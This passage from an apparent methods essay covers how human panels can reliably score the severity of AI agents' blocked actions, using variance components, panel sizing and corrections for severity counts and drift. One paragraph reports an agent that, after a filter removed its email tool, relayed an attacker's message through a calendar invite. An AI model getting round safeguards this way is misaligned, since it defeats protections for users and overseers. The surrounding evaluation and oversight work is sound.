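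But those three people have much less in common than a pharmacist, a physician and a nurse, who all studied how drugs affect the body. Judges without shared training will probably disagree more about particular cases. They also have less general knowledge to rely on. Insulin lowers blood sugar in every hospital, but a command to delete a database may be a nuisance in one company and a disaster in another. The case description therefore has to include details such as what the command would have reached, how recent the last backup was and how soon someone would have noticed.

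Writing that description is harder than summarising a wrong dose, because the reason an action is dangerous may appear forty steps earlier in the agent's log. Judges who read the whole log may each notice different things, just as Modgil's annotators flagged different steps. A summary makes the task manageable, but any mistake in it misleads every judge, so a second person should check it against the log.

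Reviews of hospital deaths may be a better guide to judging blocked actions than medication errors are. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016), 22 British specialists reviewed the case notes of 191 patients, and 13 American physicians reviewed those of 111. They estimated how likely it was that better care would have prevented each death. Like the judges of a blocked action, they worked from long records and had to imagine events that never happened. The reliability of a single review was 0.27 in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, even though the British reviewers had a day and a half of training, with practice cases in between.

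A blocked agent can also try again, whereas the danger from a prescription is usually over once a hospital pharmacist stops it. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, after a filter removed the agent's email tool, the agent passed on the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. Judges need to know whether to score only the blocked step or also what the agent would probably have done next. Scoring only the blocked step is simpler and should produce more agreement between judges, but it will understate the danger of an agent that keeps trying.

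Validity tests use published medication errors with known outcomes. No comparable set of agent actions exists, but engineers can build one by running some blocked commands on a copy of the system and recording the damage, which medicine can't do. This method works for deleted files and broken software but doesn't show how a customer would have reacted to an abusive email, so the reference cases would cover some kinds of harm much better than others.

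### A pilot with 50 actions

An organisation can test its own judges before it chooses a panel size. A suitable pilot would have about 50 varied blocked actions and nine to twelve judges, with equal numbers from security, operations and the field the actions would have affected. Every judge scores every action from 0 to 10 without discussing it, and scores ten of them again two weeks later. At five minutes per score, the pilot takes five hours per judge, or 45 to 60 hours in total.

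For automated evaluation, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise recommends a small crossed pilot that includes the factors that will vary in real use. Here those factors are the actions, the judges and their backgrounds.

The variance components from the analysis determine how many judges the panel needs. Suppose they match the invented example used earlier for professions: 4.0 for differences between actions, 0.3 for differences in harshness between backgrounds, 0.5 for differences in harshness between judges of the same background, 0.8 for disagreement between backgrounds about particular actions, and 2.4 for the remainder. The absolute coefficients below are calculated from these figures.

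| Panel | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|
| Four security specialists | 0.69 |
| An unlimited number of security specialists | 0.78 |
| One judge from each of three backgrounds | 0.75 |
| Two judges from each of three backgrounds | 0.82 |
| One from each, if only these three backgrounds matter | 0.82 |

With these components, a panel of only security specialists could never reach a reliability of 0.8. A mixed panel needs six judges if the three backgrounds represent a wider range of expertise, and three if the organisation only wants the average view of these three groups. The pilot can't settle which applies, and it will provide little evidence about how much backgrounds differ in general, because it includes only three. The practical choice is to keep all three backgrounds on every panel and describe the result as the view of those groups.

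The repeated scores show how much of the remainder comes from individual judges scoring the same case inconsistently. If most of it does, clearer instructions may help. If each judge is consistent but the judges disagree with each other, the organisers should find out why before recruiting more people, since two judges may be assuming different things about the backups.

The pilot has more judges than the final panel because a handful of judges would give a very uncertain estimate of how much judges differ in severity. Even with twelve, an estimated variance of 0.8 would be compatible with a true variance between roughly 0.4 and 2.4, ignoring differences in the judges' backgrounds. The pilot will overstate the variance between actions if it uses a wider mix of actions than are blocked in an ordinary month. Once the panel has scored a random sample of real blocked actions, the organisation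 can correct this by replacing the 4.0 with the variance between actions in that sample.

### A verdict on one action

Some decisions, such as whether to suspend an agent or warn a customer, depend on comparing a single score with a fixed threshold. These decisions call for the absolute coefficient. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as judges, gives the same advice.

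With the simpler, invented components used in the rest of this section (4.0 for actions, 0.8 for judge severity and 3.2 for the remainder), four judges are enough for a reliability of 0.8. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that if a single review has a reliability of 0.25, 12 independent reviews are needed to reach 0.8. Before a pilot, six judges would be a reasonable compromise, because they reach 0.8 if single-judge reliability is 0.4.

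AI judges could enlarge a panel cheaply, but they may not add much independent judgement. In Owiredu-Ashley's study, three language models from different companies graded agents' actions with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, yet all three rated every chain of escalating harmful actions two levels too low. Adding more such models would have raised the coefficient without correcting the error. AI judges can therefore sort cases for a human panel, but they shouldn't count as several of its members.

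### An average over many actions

A company may instead want to know the average severity of everything its safeguards blocked last month. No single action's score has to be precise for this, because errors about individual actions largely cancel. What doesn't cancel across actions is judge severity. The error variance of the average is

$$\frac{4.0}{\text{actions}} + \frac{0.8}{\text{judges}} + \frac{3.2}{\text{scores}}$$

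The next table applies this to four ways of collecting 800 scores.

| Judges | Actions | Judges per action | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 4 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 800 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 200 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 800 | 1 | 0.22 |

Scoring four times as many actions hardly helps if the same four people score them all, because their shared harshness or leniency remains. Using 20 judges who each score 40 actions halves the standard error without adding scoring time. The best of these designs gives each action only one judge, which is far too few to reach a verdict on that action.

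The advice is different for comparing two months. If the same four judges score 200 new actions each month, their harshness or leniency affects both averages equally, and the standard error of the difference is 0.22. If a new panel of four takes over in the second month, the standard error rises to 0.67. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative work with AI, had four judges whose average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Because every judge scored every submission, these differences had no effect on comparisons between teams.

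Using the same judges for every agent removes only consistent differences in how harshly the judges score. Sadab and Sakhawat had three judges each rate all eight AI models on the same 290 sentences. The coefficient for ranking the models was still only 0.34, because the judges preferred different models. Removing one judge changed which model ranked first in two of the three possible cases. With three judges, even an unlimited number of sentences would not have raised the coefficient to 0.8. A panel comparing two agents could have the same problem if, for example, one agent mostly attempts risky payments, the other mostly attempts to read private files, and the judges disagree about which is worse.

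Analysts who ignore that the same judges scored many cases will also be too confident. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two AI models using real safety and toxicity ratings. For one set of social media comments, accounting for which people had rated the same batch raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

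### More actions or more judges per action

Two studies of AI evaluation appear to disagree about whether a fixed number of ratings is better spread over many items or concentrated on fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each for half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reported that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings each on more items.

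Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) explain much of the conflict in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated human ratings and two AI models, one that matched the human answers and one with added noise, and looked for the design that best detected the difference. One or two ratings per item usually worked best when they measured accuracy against the majority vote, but the best designs had far more than ten per item when they compared the full spread of answers. For a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, detecting the difference took 1,000 ratings at one per conversation using accuracy, and 500 at 80 per conversation using the full spread.

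That second design would cover only about six conversations. It can work in a simulation where every conversation comes from the same statistical distribution, but six real conversations could easily miss an entire type of harm. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test their designs on newly collected data. Based on the findings, Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one to five raters per item are often too few. This advice is sound for capturing the range of human opinion, but it doesn't apply to a monthly average of severity, for which the calculation above favours one judge per action and many judges overall.

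A company that follows that design still needs some actions to be scored by more than one judge. If every action has a single judge, analysts can't tell whether a high severity score reflects a severe action or a harsh judge. Having all 20 judges score the same 10 or 20 actions would solve this.

### A count of severe actions

Organisations often want to report how many blocked actions would have caused severe harm, but these counts tend to be too high even when the judges are right on average. Suppose that the true scores, meaning the averages that all possible judges would give, are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a variance of 4.0, and that "severe" means above 7. Then 6.7% of actions are truly severe, but one judge's scores would rate about 14% as severe, and the mean scores of four judges about 9%.

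The count rises because far more actions lie just below the cutoff for severe than just above it, so random error moves more actions over the cutoff than back under it. Of 1,000 actions, 67 would be truly severe. The four-judge means would put 90 over the cutoff, or 9%, made up of 50 truly severe actions and 40 false alarms. That 9% is an average over possible panels. A panel one standard deviation harsher than average would report 12%, and one that much milder would report 6%.

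Estimates of the preventable share of hospital deaths ranged from 6% to 27% in earlier studies cited by Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*. In Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' British data, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in 9.3% of individual reviews. After the researchers removed the variation due to reviewers, the share fell below 1%.

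Voting has the same problem. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) estimated that a majority vote among three reviewers can overstate the number of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with a panel of about 50. They expect substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below 20% and reliability is low to moderate. Both conditions would probably hold when judges decide which blocked actions are severe.

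Statistical correction takes much less work than using a panel of 50 judges. In the invented example, the means of four judges have a variance of 5.0, and the pilot shows that 1.0 of this is error. A normal distribution with the remaining variance of 4.0 has 6.7% of its scores above 7, which is the correct share. Real scores may bunch near zero with a long tail of serious cases, in which case analysts should fit a distribution with that shape instead of a normal one.

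Another correction, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* reviews, uses the panel's error rates:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{share called severe} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

The four judges in the example call 9.0% of actions severe. They recognise 75% of the truly severe ones and wrongly flag 4.2% of the others, so the formula also gives about 6.7%. To estimate those rates, the organisation needs a much larger panel to rescore a sample of actions. A random sample of 100 would contain only about seven severe ones, so it makes sense to include extra high-scoring actions and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

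Manaseki-Holland and colleagues object to all such counts. They see no evidence that reviewers' estimates do more than rank cases, so a cut-off can't separate preventable deaths from the rest. The same objection applies to blocked actions until someone has compared scores with measured damage. A corrected count estimates how many actions a very large panel would call severe, and a company should not publish it as the number of disasters prevented.

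### Staffing and two-stage scoring

Four judges spent a combined total of about three minutes scoring a medication error. A blocked action will take longer to read, so the next table assumes five minutes per judge for each action. It shows the staff time and expected results for 1,000 actions, of which 67 are truly severe. The accuracy figures come from the same invented components.

| Procedure | Hours | Severe actions found | False alarms |
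|---|---|---|---|
| One judge on every action | 83 | 44 | 101 |
| Two judges on every action | 167 | 47 | 63 |
| Four judges on every action | 333 | 50 | 40 |
| Two on every action, four more on the 15% nearest the cut-off | 217 | 51 | 38 |

The two-stage procedure does at least as well as having four judges score every action, and it saves about 117 hours. It adds judges only for actions whose mean score from the first group is between about 6 and 8, where another opinion is most likely to change the result. The second group should not see the first group's scores, and the final score should be the mean of all six judges' scores.

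Rescoring only some of the actions can also bias the count. A manager might prefer to double-check only the actions that the first two judges called severe, because those lead to costly investigations. In the example, having four more judges score those actions would cut the count from 110 to about 62. This is close to the true count of 67 only by luck, because the extra judges remove false alarms but cannot find severe actions that the first two scored too low. With a more reliable first stage or a different mix of actions, the remaining false alarms and the missed severe actions would not balance.

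The procedure in the table avoids most of this bias by rescoring actions on both sides of the line, but it still misses severe actions with a first mean below 6. There would be about eight of these among roughly 800 low-scoring actions. The organisation can check for them by having four more judges score a random sample of 100 low-scoring actions, which takes another 33 hours. The sample would contain about one severe action on average. If it contains none, the number among all 800 is probably below about 24. A sample of this size can show whether the first stage misses a large number of severe actions, but it can't give a precise estimate if the number is small.

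Analysts shouldn't calculate reliability from the rescored actions alone, because these were chosen for being borderline and differ less from each other than ordinary actions do. Calling in a third judge only after a disagreement also distorts the reliability estimates, as Brennan warns.

### Detecting drift and reporting disagreement

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, notes that judges can become harsher or milder over time and that this drift needs monitoring. A hospital committee in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found more adverse events when it reviewed the same records a second time. Judges of blocked actions may drift further because they learn about unfamiliar systems as they work.

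A small drift in the judges' scoring can look like a change in the agents' behavior. In the invented example, if four judges became half a point harsher, the share of actions scored above 7 would rise from 9% to 13%, even if the agents attempted the same actions as before.

The organisers can detect this by including the same ten unlabelled anchor actions in each month's batch. Suppose that 1.2 of the remainder variance is inconsistency within judges, as in the earlier example. The change in a four-judge panel's average for the anchors has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so a shift of half a point would be noticeable. For a single judge the standard error is 0.49, and only a shift of about a point would be clear. If one judge leaves, the anchors also help separate the effect of the replacement from drift among the judges who stay.

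The anchor descriptions must hold the facts about the system constant. Otherwise, judges who know that the company has since installed better backups may score the same deletion lower, and the organisers would mistake the lower scores for leniency. Judges may also remember distinctive cases, so it is worth rotating several sets of anchors.

Finally, the panel should report the spread of scores for each action along with the mean. Scores of 1, 2, 8 and 9, for example, may mean that only two judges noticed a missing backup, or that the judges disagree on principle, as the psychiatrists did in the study by Jafari and colleagues.

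With the components used here, four judges' scores for one action typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and by chance alone it would exceed 3.2 for about one action in twenty. The scores of 1, 2, 8 and 9 have a standard deviation of 4.1, so someone should check the facts of that case before anyone relies on its mean of 5.
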